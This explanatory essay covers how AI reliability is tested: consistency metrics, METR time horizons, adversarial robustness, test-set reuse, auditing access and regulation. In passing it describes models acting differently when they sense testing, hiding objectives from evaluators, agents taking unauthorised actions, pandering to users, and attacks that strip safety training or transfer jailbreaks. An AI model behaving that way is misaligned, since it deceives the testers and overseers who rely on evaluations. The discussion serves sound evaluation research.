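When the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the ratio is 1, regardless of how often the model gets the question wrong. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented answers to confirm this. A model that is right 8 times in 9 scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times in 9 and the right answer once scores 0.125, although both give their most common answer equally often.

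The problem carries over to whole sets of questions, where error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and is right six times in ten on each of the others. It differs from its usual answer in 20 runs and is wrong in 70, so its error-incoherence is 0.29. The large model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and is right nine times in ten on each of the others. It differs from its usual answer in 9 runs and is wrong in 19, so its error-incoherence is 0.47. The large model scores higher because it makes fewer consistent errors, even though it changes its answer less than half as often.

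Graham and colleagues then measured inconsistency in four other ways:

- The entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the options.
- How often two runs disagree.
- How often a run departs from the model's most common answer.
- How often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. They also fell on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

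This leaves little support for the idea that larger models behave more erratically on multiple-choice questions. In some families, however, inconsistent errors still make up a larger share of the larger models' remaining errors on the hardest questions. This may help testers, because repeating a question can reveal errors that change from run to run. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged.

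Graham and colleagues did not re-measure the coding or step-by-step experiments, where the answers are not single letters. Their argument also does not refute Hägele and colleagues' other main finding, that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not provide enough evidence to establish the paper's conclusion. For example, questions that take longer are usually harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are easy to confuse. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones had much higher error-incoherence and nearly the same accuracy, so difficulty alone cannot explain the result. It is still unclear whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on attempts that are already going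 wrong.

Graham and colleagues' own test also shows how much training matters when size is fixed. They asked 16 commercial models 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each, and had another language model group compatible answers. On average, a commercial model's answers to a question fell into the equivalent of 1.06 groups. They then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4.1, on narrow sets of examples. For a version trained to write insecure code, the figure was about 2.4. That version also got worse at school mathematics, but other fine-tuned versions contradicted themselves more often than GPT-4.1 without getting worse at mathematics. Fine-tuning adds no significant number of weights to the network, so size cannot explain these differences.

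The commercial models' good scores here are compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and each question needed only one reply, whereas an agent's task may take 50 steps. If each step goes right 99.5% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, the agent completes the task only 78% of the time.

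### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The research organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. Both horizons come from this curve.

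These are METR's first published estimates for three models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 162 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon than Claude Opus 4.5 but a much shorter 50% horizon. Someone choosing a model for unattended work on half-hour tasks could easily pick the wrong one by looking only at the 50% horizon.

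METR has revised its 50% estimates since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), based on a larger set of tasks, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then describes how correcting a modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file on October 6, 2026, lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The ratio between the two horizons depends on how steep the fitted curve is, so it may well be even less certain than the 50% estimates.

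The curve is also a poor guide to very high reliability. Extending the first curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Most of METR's tasks are far longer, so this figure depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

An 80% horizon does not show how consistent a model is either. A model that fails the same fifth of half-hour tasks on every attempt has the same horizon as one that fails each half-hour task on a fifth of its attempts.

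### Deliberate attacks

Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for the input change that does the most damage. An attack on the hazard classifier might change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, yet make the classifier miss a pedestrian. Resistance to such attacks is called adversarial robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason to expect robustness to require large models. Fitting n training examples exactly takes roughly n parameters. They prove that fitting noisy examples smoothly takes roughly n·d, where d is how many numbers describe each input. More precisely, if L is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in the input, a model with p parameters that fits the noise must have

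L ≥ about √(nd / p)

When inputs vary in many independent directions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, typically within about L/√d of its average. Any given such function therefore has a probability of only roughly e^(−nd/L²) of matching the noise in n labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

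The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, each described by 3,072 numbers, so nd is about 154 million. For the network with 1.65 million weights that memorised it, √(nd/p) is about 10, and for a network with 154 million weights it is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the larger network could therefore be about ten times smoother. Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, so the size needed for that smoothness is probably smaller.

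The law implies that a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but not that a large one will, because ordinary training does not optimize for the smoothest fit. The law also does not apply to models that never fit the noise, which probably include many large language models.

Experiments suggest that size helps mainly when developers train models to resist attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) varied model size, data quantity and data quality on CIFAR-10. Their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly, whereas the best models classify nearly 100% of unaltered images correctly. Their fitted trend for accuracy on attacked images levels off at about 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer shows its original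 class.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) found that, without training to resist attacks, larger language models were not consistently harder to attack. With such training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust but more computation. Attacks also succeeded more often when attackers used more computation. Anyone claiming that a larger model is more robust therefore needs to state how much computation the attacker used.

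### A comparison that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train one family of models at several sizes, with the same data and the same later training, and save several versions of each along the way. Testers could then compare an early version of a large model with a late version of a small one that solves the same share of tasks. Average accuracy could not explain any difference in reliability between the two. Testers could also compare versions of one model with different success rates to see how reliability changes with capability when size is fixed.

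The Qwen3 experiments come closest to this comparison, but Qwen's developers trained the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger ones, so the models differ in training as well as size. Hägele and colleagues also used the largest model's reasoning to decide which questions were hard. In the new comparison, people would choose the tasks and rate their difficulty beforehand, and check the answer key for mistakes.

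Each version should attempt each task at least 30 times. Even with 30 attempts, the standard error of an 80% success rate is about 7 percentage points. Testing three versions of each of four sizes on 200 tasks would therefore take 72,000 runs, which is expensive for long tasks but feasible for a large developer. Testers would also reword the tasks, record the models' stated confidence, and give attackers the same computing budget against every model.

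The most direct test of predictability would be to use half of a model's runs to predict which tasks it will fail in the other half. If larger models' failures are easier to predict than those of smaller models with the same accuracy, size itself makes failures more predictable. If they are equally easy to predict, the advantage comes from capability, and a smaller model trained to the same accuracy would be just as dependable. The comparison should include both single answers and long tasks, because the result might differ between them.

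## The case for judging a model by its behaviour alone

The strongest argument for relying on behaviour alone is that a tester can measure a particular model's error rate without knowing whether large models are generally more reliable than small ones. The tester runs the model on new inputs and counts its mistakes. The precision of the resulting error rate depends on the number of inputs, not on the model's complexity.

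### A margin of error that ignores complexity

Suppose the developers of the hazard classifier have finished it and then draw n new photographs at random. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets photograph i wrong and 0 otherwise. If the true error rate is r, each Zᵢ averages r, and the measured error rate r̂ is the mean of the n values. Whenever r̂ exceeds r by t or more, exp(s Σ(Zᵢ − r)) is at least exp(snt) for any positive s, so

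P(r̂ − r ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) × average of exp(s Σ(Zᵢ − r))

Because the photographs are independent, the average on the right is a product of n averages, one for each photograph. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that each of these is at most exp(s²/8). The whole right-hand side is then at most exp(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for underestimates, so

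P(|r̂ − r| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the margin of error:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is ±1.36 percentage points. The formula has no term for the model's complexity, so the margin is the same whether the model has ten weights or a trillion. The VC bound includes such a term because training chooses the model using the same examples that measure its error, whereas here the developers chose the model before the test photographs arrived.

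Hoeffding's margin has to cover every possible error rate, including 50%, where the measured rate varies most. For an error rate near 1%, the binomial approximation, ±1.96√(r̂(1 − r̂)/n), gives a margin of only about ±0.2 points. A measured rate of 1% therefore supports the claim that the classifier errs on at most 2% of images if the tester uses the binomial approximation, but not if the tester uses Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the upper limit at 2.36%. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to one point would take about 18,400 photographs.

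Anyone who also wants to inspect the classifier's workings therefore has to say what inspection would add to a guarantee of this kind.

### When the guarantee holds

Testers have to test the version of the model that is in use. Developers often compress a network to fit on a small computer, such as one in a vehicle, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that quality guarantees for the original do not necessarily apply to the compressed version.

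The photographs also have to be independent. If the 10,000 photographs came from 500 drives, with 20 nearly identical frames from each, the classifier might get all 20 frames from a drive right or all 20 wrong. The test would then contain only 500 independent results, and Hoeffding's margin would be ±6.1 points.

The test photographs also have to represent the conditions of use. The original test set did not do so for the haulage firm, which does half its driving at night. The last condition is that nobody has used the photographs to choose or adjust the model. Developers often break this condition, and researchers have studied the consequences in detail.

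### Reusing a test set

Testing several finished models on the same photographs does little harm. For the margin to hold for all k of them at once, each must have a failure probability of only δ/k, which gives

t = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

For 50 models and 10,000 photographs, the margin is ±1.95 points, and even for a million models it is only ±2.96.

However, this assumes that the developers fixed all the models beforehand. In practice, they look at one score and then decide what to try next. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the model and the test set are then no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't directly apply. This is true even if the developers never see the test examples.

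Suppose someone submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers for the 10,000 photographs and learns each list's score. They reverse every list that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer for each photograph across all the lists. These majority answers will score about 60% on these photographs, although the method has learned nothing about hazards and would score 50% on new ones.

One defence is the Ladder, a method by Blum and Hardt that publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Whoever submitted the random lists would then learn nothing from most of them. The test set would need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who react mainly to convincing improvements get much of this protection without a formal mechanism.

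Allouah and Duchi show that the protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because a model can then be the best in many ways. For example, a classifier that is mediocre overall may be the best at night. In the worst case, the necessary test-set size grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions. They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models, then combining the rules by majority vote. When the attacker saw only new overall records, its final entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials on average. When it saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, this happened in 95.2% of trials.

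These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary development seems to do much less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had reused the originals for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

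Each percentage point that models gained on the old test sets corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This is evidence against reuse of the old test sets as the cause of the drop. Reuse should have hurt later models most, because their developers had had more chances to tune them to the old images. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

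Competitions on the website Kaggle provide similar evidence. Entrants could check their progress against one test set, but a second, unused one decided the result. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public and final rankings in over a hundred of these competitions and, according to Allouah and Duchi, found little evidence of severe overfitting. The title of a paper by Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, suggests one possible reason. If two classifiers give different answers on only 20 of 10,000 photographs, their scores can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, so choosing the higher-scoring one cannot inflate the result by much.

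Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set raises a model's score. They trained 36,000 models on two image-style and three language benchmarks. In each run they trained one architecture with 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best combination twice, once with separate validation data and once with the test set. On CIFAR-10, test-set tuning did not improve the score in 48.3% of runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same settings. On a paraphrase-detection task, this happened in only 12.9% of runs. The average gain was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the model rankings hardly changed as long as the researchers tuned every model the same way.

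Thirty combinations is a small search, though a check with 100 gave similar results for one network. A bigger limitation is that a regulator needs the actual error rate, while an unchanged ranking is enough only for choosing between models. If developers test 50 independent versions that all have a true error rate of 1%, the best will have a measured error rate of about 0.8% by luck. On ImageNet, the sampling error was at most about one percentage point, but the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% on new images.

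*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a proposal by Arora and Zhang for estimating the damage: count the bits needed to describe the model to a hypothetical referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If 20 bits are enough, the developers have in effect chosen from about a million models, which gives the margin of ±2.96 points given earlier. A model that needs thousands of bits may contain a lot of information from the test set.

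With language models, developers can also overfit the prompt. Some procedures use benchmark questions to search for the best prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating how well the whole search procedure does on new questions instead of reporting the winning prompt's score.

### Choosing what to test

Testers who want an error rate for a particular user should sample from that user's operational profile. The haulage firm could use its driving logs to work out how often each condition occurs, test the classifier on random photographs from each, and weight the results by frequency. With 5,000 day and 5,000 night photographs, and the earlier error rates of 0.5% and 5.5%, the estimate is 3.0% with a margin of about ±0.3 points. Reweighting the old test set would give the same estimate, but with a margin of about ±0.7 points, because it has only 1,000 night photographs.

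Random sampling finds rare failures inefficiently, and somebody has to label every image. Metamorphic testing avoids the labels by checking how a model's answers relate to each other. For example, a photograph shows a hazard if and only if its mirror image does. Suppose testers mirror 1,000 unlabelled photographs and the classifier changes its answer on 30 of them. One answer in each pair must be wrong, so the classifier made at least 30 mistakes in 2,000 answers, an error rate of at least 1.5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that metamorphic testing combined with random inputs found critical errors in the obstacle-detection module of a self-driving system.

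Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a classifier that never reports a hazard would pass the mirror test. Choosing a relation that is true also takes knowledge of the subject. Mirroring would be a bad test for a model that reads road signs, since it can change what a sign means.

Differential testing compares several models built for the same job. If three hazard classifiers disagree on 200 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs, people need to label only those 200 to find out which models were wrong. The method misses any mistake that all three make, and models trained on similar photographs may well share mistakes.

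In perturbation testing, testers change an input in small steps and record when the answer changes. They might darken 500 photographs of hazards by 10%, 20% and 30% and find that the classifier still catches 490, 485 and 350 of them. An average of the three results would hide the sudden drop at 30%.

Failures may also depend on a combination of conditions, such as black ice in low sun. Combinatorial testing covers combinations systematically. With three conditions that each have two settings, there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of settings:

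| Test | Light | Surface | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | town |
| 2 | day | icy | motorway |
| 3 | night | dry | motorway |
| 4 | night | icy | town |

Ten such conditions give 1,024 combinations, yet six tests can cover every pair. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite studies of ordinary software in which interactions among six or fewer factors triggered most failures. Whether this holds for images is less clear, because two photographs of an icy motorway by day can differ in ways no tester thought to list. Testers should therefore use several photographs for each combination they test. These tests also give rare and common conditions equal weight, so their failure rate does not estimate the failure rate in use.

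Behavioural checklists organise tests by the abilities a model should have. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known one, CheckList, for language models in 2020. For each ability, such as handling negation, a tester writes up to three kinds of test. Take a model that judges whether a review is favourable:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with an obvious answer. "The food was not good" is unfavourable.
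- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the name of one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way. Adding "the service was awful" shouldn't make the review more favourable.

CheckList's templates turn each test idea into hundreds of examples. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. This suggests that a model with a high average score can still make many mistakes that testers can find easily once they search systematically. But a checklist covers only the abilities that someone thought to include.

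In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail. The testers first agree on what counts as a failure and how much time and computation the attackers may use. The attackers adapt each attempt to earlier results, log everything they try, and report the failures they find. Developers can fix these failures and keep the attacks that caused them as permanent tests. A successful attack proves that a failure exists but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. If the attackers find no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled and well equipped they were.

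### Neuron coverage

Testers would benefit from knowing when they have tried enough inputs. For ordinary software, they can measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests execute. Tests cannot expose a mistake in a statement they never run.

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as an equivalent for neural networks. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its activation above a threshold. If the tests cover 800 of a network's 1,000 neurons, coverage is 80%. Measuring coverage requires white-box access, although the tests themselves are still behavioural.

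Neuron coverage is a poor analogue of code coverage because a network's behaviour depends on how its neurons combine. Suppose a network has two neurons and fails only when both are active. One test can activate only the first and another only the second, which gives 100% coverage without triggering the failure.

Experiments have also produced evidence against neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to increase coverage, and found that higher coverage led to fewer defects detected, less natural inputs and predictions more skewed towards certain classes. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, later studies found little or no correlation between neuron coverage and how well a set of tests examines a network. Newer measures are based on the test data instead, for example on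 how much the inputs differ from the training data. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that these measures don't account for the conditions in which people will use the model, so a high score still doesn't mean that the testing was enough.

### How the Pentagon organises testing

A large buyer has to organise these methods into a testing programme. In May 2024, the Pentagon's AI office announced four testing frameworks, for the model, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and its operation in the field (CDAO, 2024). For the hazard classifier, testers would begin with held-out photographs. They would then connect it to the camera and brakes, check how drivers respond to its alarms, and finally test the whole vehicle on realistic missions. A classifier could pass the first stage and fail the third if drivers had learned to ignore it because of its false alarms.

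The Department of Defense wants testers involved from the start of development, because developers keep refining a model and each refinement needs evaluating. This makes reusing test data a practical problem. If a team tests every version on the same images, its refinements will start to fit those images in particular, and the scores will become a less reliable measure of how the model performs on new ones.

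*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the department to set up a team under the head of CDAO and to complete a standard assessment framework, a successor to the 2024 frameworks, by June 1, 2027. The framework must set performance standards and testing procedures, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other criteria.

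The department is also under pressure to move faster. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and that a new board can waive testing requirements not set by law. They argue that rushing evaluation defeats its purpose, because soldiers will not trust a model if nobody has identified how it fails. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Congress's audit office, found that CDAO has workforce and collaboration problems in overseeing responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

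Automation may make the deadline more realistic. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a call for a common testing system that would accept any contractor's model. The system would run mission-specific benchmarks and automated red-teaming, and compare people working alone, AI alone and the two together. With the tests ready in advance, a month could be enough for a useful evaluation. But if contractors see their scores on every benchmark, they will have the detailed feedback that Allouah and Duchi found easiest to exploit.

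### Acting on behaviour without an explanation

Bad behaviour in tests can be enough reason to cancel a model's release, even if nobody knows the cause. For example, a developer can cancel the release of an AI agent that repeatedly takes unauthorised actions in internal tests. Good behaviour is weaker evidence for releasing a model, because the tests may have missed something.

Medicine seems to offer a precedent for approving things based on their behaviour. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane only showed in 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it helps. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue that evidence of accuracy should matter more than explainability in medical AI. A patient would surely prefer a drug that works in a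 large randomised trial, even if nobody knows how, to a well-understood drug that doesn't work.

The comparison with drugs is a fair reply to the view that we should never rely on what we cannot explain. It is a weaker case for testing behaviour alone, because drug regulators also look at a drug's chemistry, its effects in animals and how the body absorbs it, and they keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. A drug's composition also stays the same after the trial, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks, and each update is in effect a new drug. Finally, a language model may behave differently when there are signs that someone is testing it, which a tablet cannot do.

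## The case for explaining and inspecting the model as well

A test records a model's outputs for certain inputs, and testers have to infer from these how it will behave on others. People who also want to look inside the model argue that this inference is risky, because very different computations can produce the same outputs on a test.

### Models that agree on every test

Suppose a lookup table contains the 10,000 test photographs with their correct labels and returns "no hazard" for any other picture. It would score 100% on the test and miss almost every hazard on the road. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about cases nobody has observed. If N pictures are possible, there are 2^N ways to sort them into hazards and non-hazards. The test rules out all but one in 2^10,000 of these, but those that remain include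 every way of sorting the other N − 10,000 pictures.

Defenders of behavioural testing can fairly reply that the table passes only because its builder had the test photographs. If the tester draws new photographs at random after the table is built, the table will miss their hazards, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a bad model passes by luck. Underdetermination is therefore no objection to an error rate measured on fresh, representative inputs. It still weakens conclusions about inputs that the sample did not represent, and about models that were built using the test answers or can distinguish test inputs from others.

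A language model's training text may well include the answers to its tests, because developers train on much of the public web, including many benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, cites a finding that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score.

A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut. Suppose two classifiers both detect 99% of the pedestrians in photographs of town streets, but one responds to the shape of a person and the other mostly to the crossing where people usually walk. They will disagree about a driver who gets out of a broken-down car on a motorway, where there is no crossing. A tester might think to include such a photograph, but a tester who knew what each classifier responds to could predict that the second would fail and choose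 the test photographs accordingly. If two models agreed on every possible input, the difference in how they work would matter only to people who wanted to modify them.

### What each level of access allows

The best-known argument for giving testers more access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. They list which techniques an auditor can use at each level of access. Their grey-box column assumes that the auditor can see the model's output probabilities, and their white-box access includes permission to fine-tune the model:

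| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and attacks written by hand | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | no |
| Attacks on the activations | no | no | yes | no |
| Study of internal mechanisms | no | no | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | no |
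| Review of training data, methods and code | no | no | no | yes |

Gradients greatly reduce the computation needed for attacks. To measure how the hazard score responds to each pixel of a 100-by-100 picture, a tester with black-box access has to change the pixels slightly, one at a time, which takes 10,001 runs. A tester with white-box access gets all 10,000 sensitivities from one backward pass through the network, which takes only a few times as much computation as a single run. According to Casper and colleagues, many black-box attacks are indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an open model and then trying the same text on the closed one.

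Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples. A model that refuses all dangerous requests in a black-box test may therefore still be able to answer them, which matters if someone steals its weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune it.

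Much of this is a case for access, not explanation, because an auditor can use gradients and fine-tuning without understanding how the model works. Casper and colleagues argue for explanation separately, using the example of a language model that might tell conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only compare the model's answers. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If they can't, that would be stronger evidence than similar answers that the model treats both groups alike.

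In practice, this check would often be inconclusive. A capable model given the statement "I am a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact, whether or not it panders to the user. Failing to find the representation would show only that one kind of classifier could not detect it.

Developers worry that auditors with more access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto" white-box access, where auditors can run any procedure on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. They also suggest on-site visits, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors for nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site evaluation but consider it not yet feasible, so they focus on securing remote access.

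### What regulators ask for

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws now presume evidence that behavioural tests cannot supply. They name three claims that these tests cannot verify: that a model has no hidden objectives, that it resists the early steps towards a loss of control, and that its catastrophic capabilities stay within bounds. Testers cannot distinguish a model that hides an objective during testing from a model without one, because both leave the same record.

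They accept that behavioural evidence is enough for many other claims, such as limits on bias, robustness to specified changes, or the presence of a capability. Their best example of a well-matched scheme is Singapore's AI Verify, which mostly covers properties that testers can measure.

The two laws they discuss most are less demanding than their title suggests. One is the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The other is California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

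| Claim | Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden objectives | No mention | No mention, but a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls can be a reportable incident |
| Resistance to loss of control | Assess and mitigate systemic risks in general | Assess catastrophic risks, which include a model evading control and causing mass harm |
| Bounded catastrophic capability | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing | Publish how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds |

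Both laws require developers to assess risks and address them, but neither requires proof that a model has no hidden objective, or mentions inspecting its internals. Seth and Sankarapu arrive at the three claims by working out what would have to be true of a model for the paperwork to mean much. Their argument is a reasonable criticism of the laws, but it goes beyond what the laws demand.

Seth and Sankarapu also wrongly say that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 is one of the four legal and policy instruments, out of 21, that they say they checked against the primary text, so their descriptions of the other 17 need checking too.

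Their example from the AI Act's *Article 14* is more convincing. The article will apply to high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. According to the text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the people overseeing a system should be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the interpretation tools available. The clause sets no standard for how accurate those tools must be, so a company could comply by supplying an explanation that looks convincing but is wrong. How likely that is depends on the method that produced the explanation.

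### Explanations from queries alone

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It explains a single prediction with a local surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the opaque one on similar inputs. For a photograph, the steps are:

1. Make many altered versions by greying out different regions.
2. Run the classifier on each version and record its score.
3. Give more weight to versions closer to the original.
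4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions are visible.

The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. Suppose a photograph has two regions of interest, a pedestrian and a crossing, and the classifier returns these hazard scores:

| Pedestrian | Crossing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.1 |
| visible | hidden | 0.3 |
| hidden | visible | 0.2 |
| visible | visible | 0.9 |

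If all four versions get equal weight, the best-fitting linear formula has a coefficient of 0.45 for the pedestrian and 0.35 for the crossing. If the version with both regions hidden gets no weight because it is too far from the original, the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.6. The explanation therefore depends on how the versions are weighted, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who produced it together. To compute them, we reveal the regions one at a time, note how much each one adds, and average over all possible orders. The pedestrian adds 0.2 if revealed first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.7 if revealed second (from 0.2 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is 0.45. The crossing adds 0.1 if revealed first and 0.6 if revealed second, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

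These values are correct, but they leave out the most important fact about this classifier, which is that it needs both regions. On a motorway, where there is no crossing, a pedestrian scores only 0.3. The table of four scores shows this directly, but someone who saw only the Shapley values could easily conclude that the classifier recognises pedestrians.

The number of model runs needed to compute exact Shapley values also doubles with each added region. Two regions require four runs, and 20 require 2^20, or about a million. In practice, programs use a random sample of the combinations, which adds sampling error. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many weights the model has, although each run of a larger model takes more compute.

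Both methods depend on altered images that no camera would produce, and a model may react to a grey patch in ways that have little to do with the missing pedestrian. Casper and colleagues warn that an adversary can exploit such methods to produce misleading explanations of harmful decisions. For example, a dishonest lender's model could recognise the unnatural inputs and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Casper and colleagues also say that the reasons a language model gives for an answer tend not to match its actual reasoning, so asking it to explain itself is not reliable either.

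### Gradient attributions

With white-box access, a tester can display the score's gradient at each pixel as a picture called a saliency map. The map highlights the pixels to which the score is most sensitive.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ measure how visible the pedestrian and the crossing are, from 0 to 1, and that the classifier computes

score = 0.1 + 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂

This formula gives the four scores in the table. When both regions are fully visible, the gradients are 0.7 for the pedestrian and 0.6 for the crossing. A refinement called integrated gradients averages each gradient as both regions fade in together from invisible to fully visible, which gives 0.45 for the pedestrian and 0.35 for the crossing.

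Plain gradients give 0.7 and 0.6, which are how far the score would fall if one region disappeared. Shapley values and integrated gradients give 0.45 and 0.35, which divide up the whole rise from a picture with neither region. LIME can give either pair, and both are correct. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement may be harmless because the methods are measuring different quantities, and a user can resolve it by deciding which quantity to ask for.

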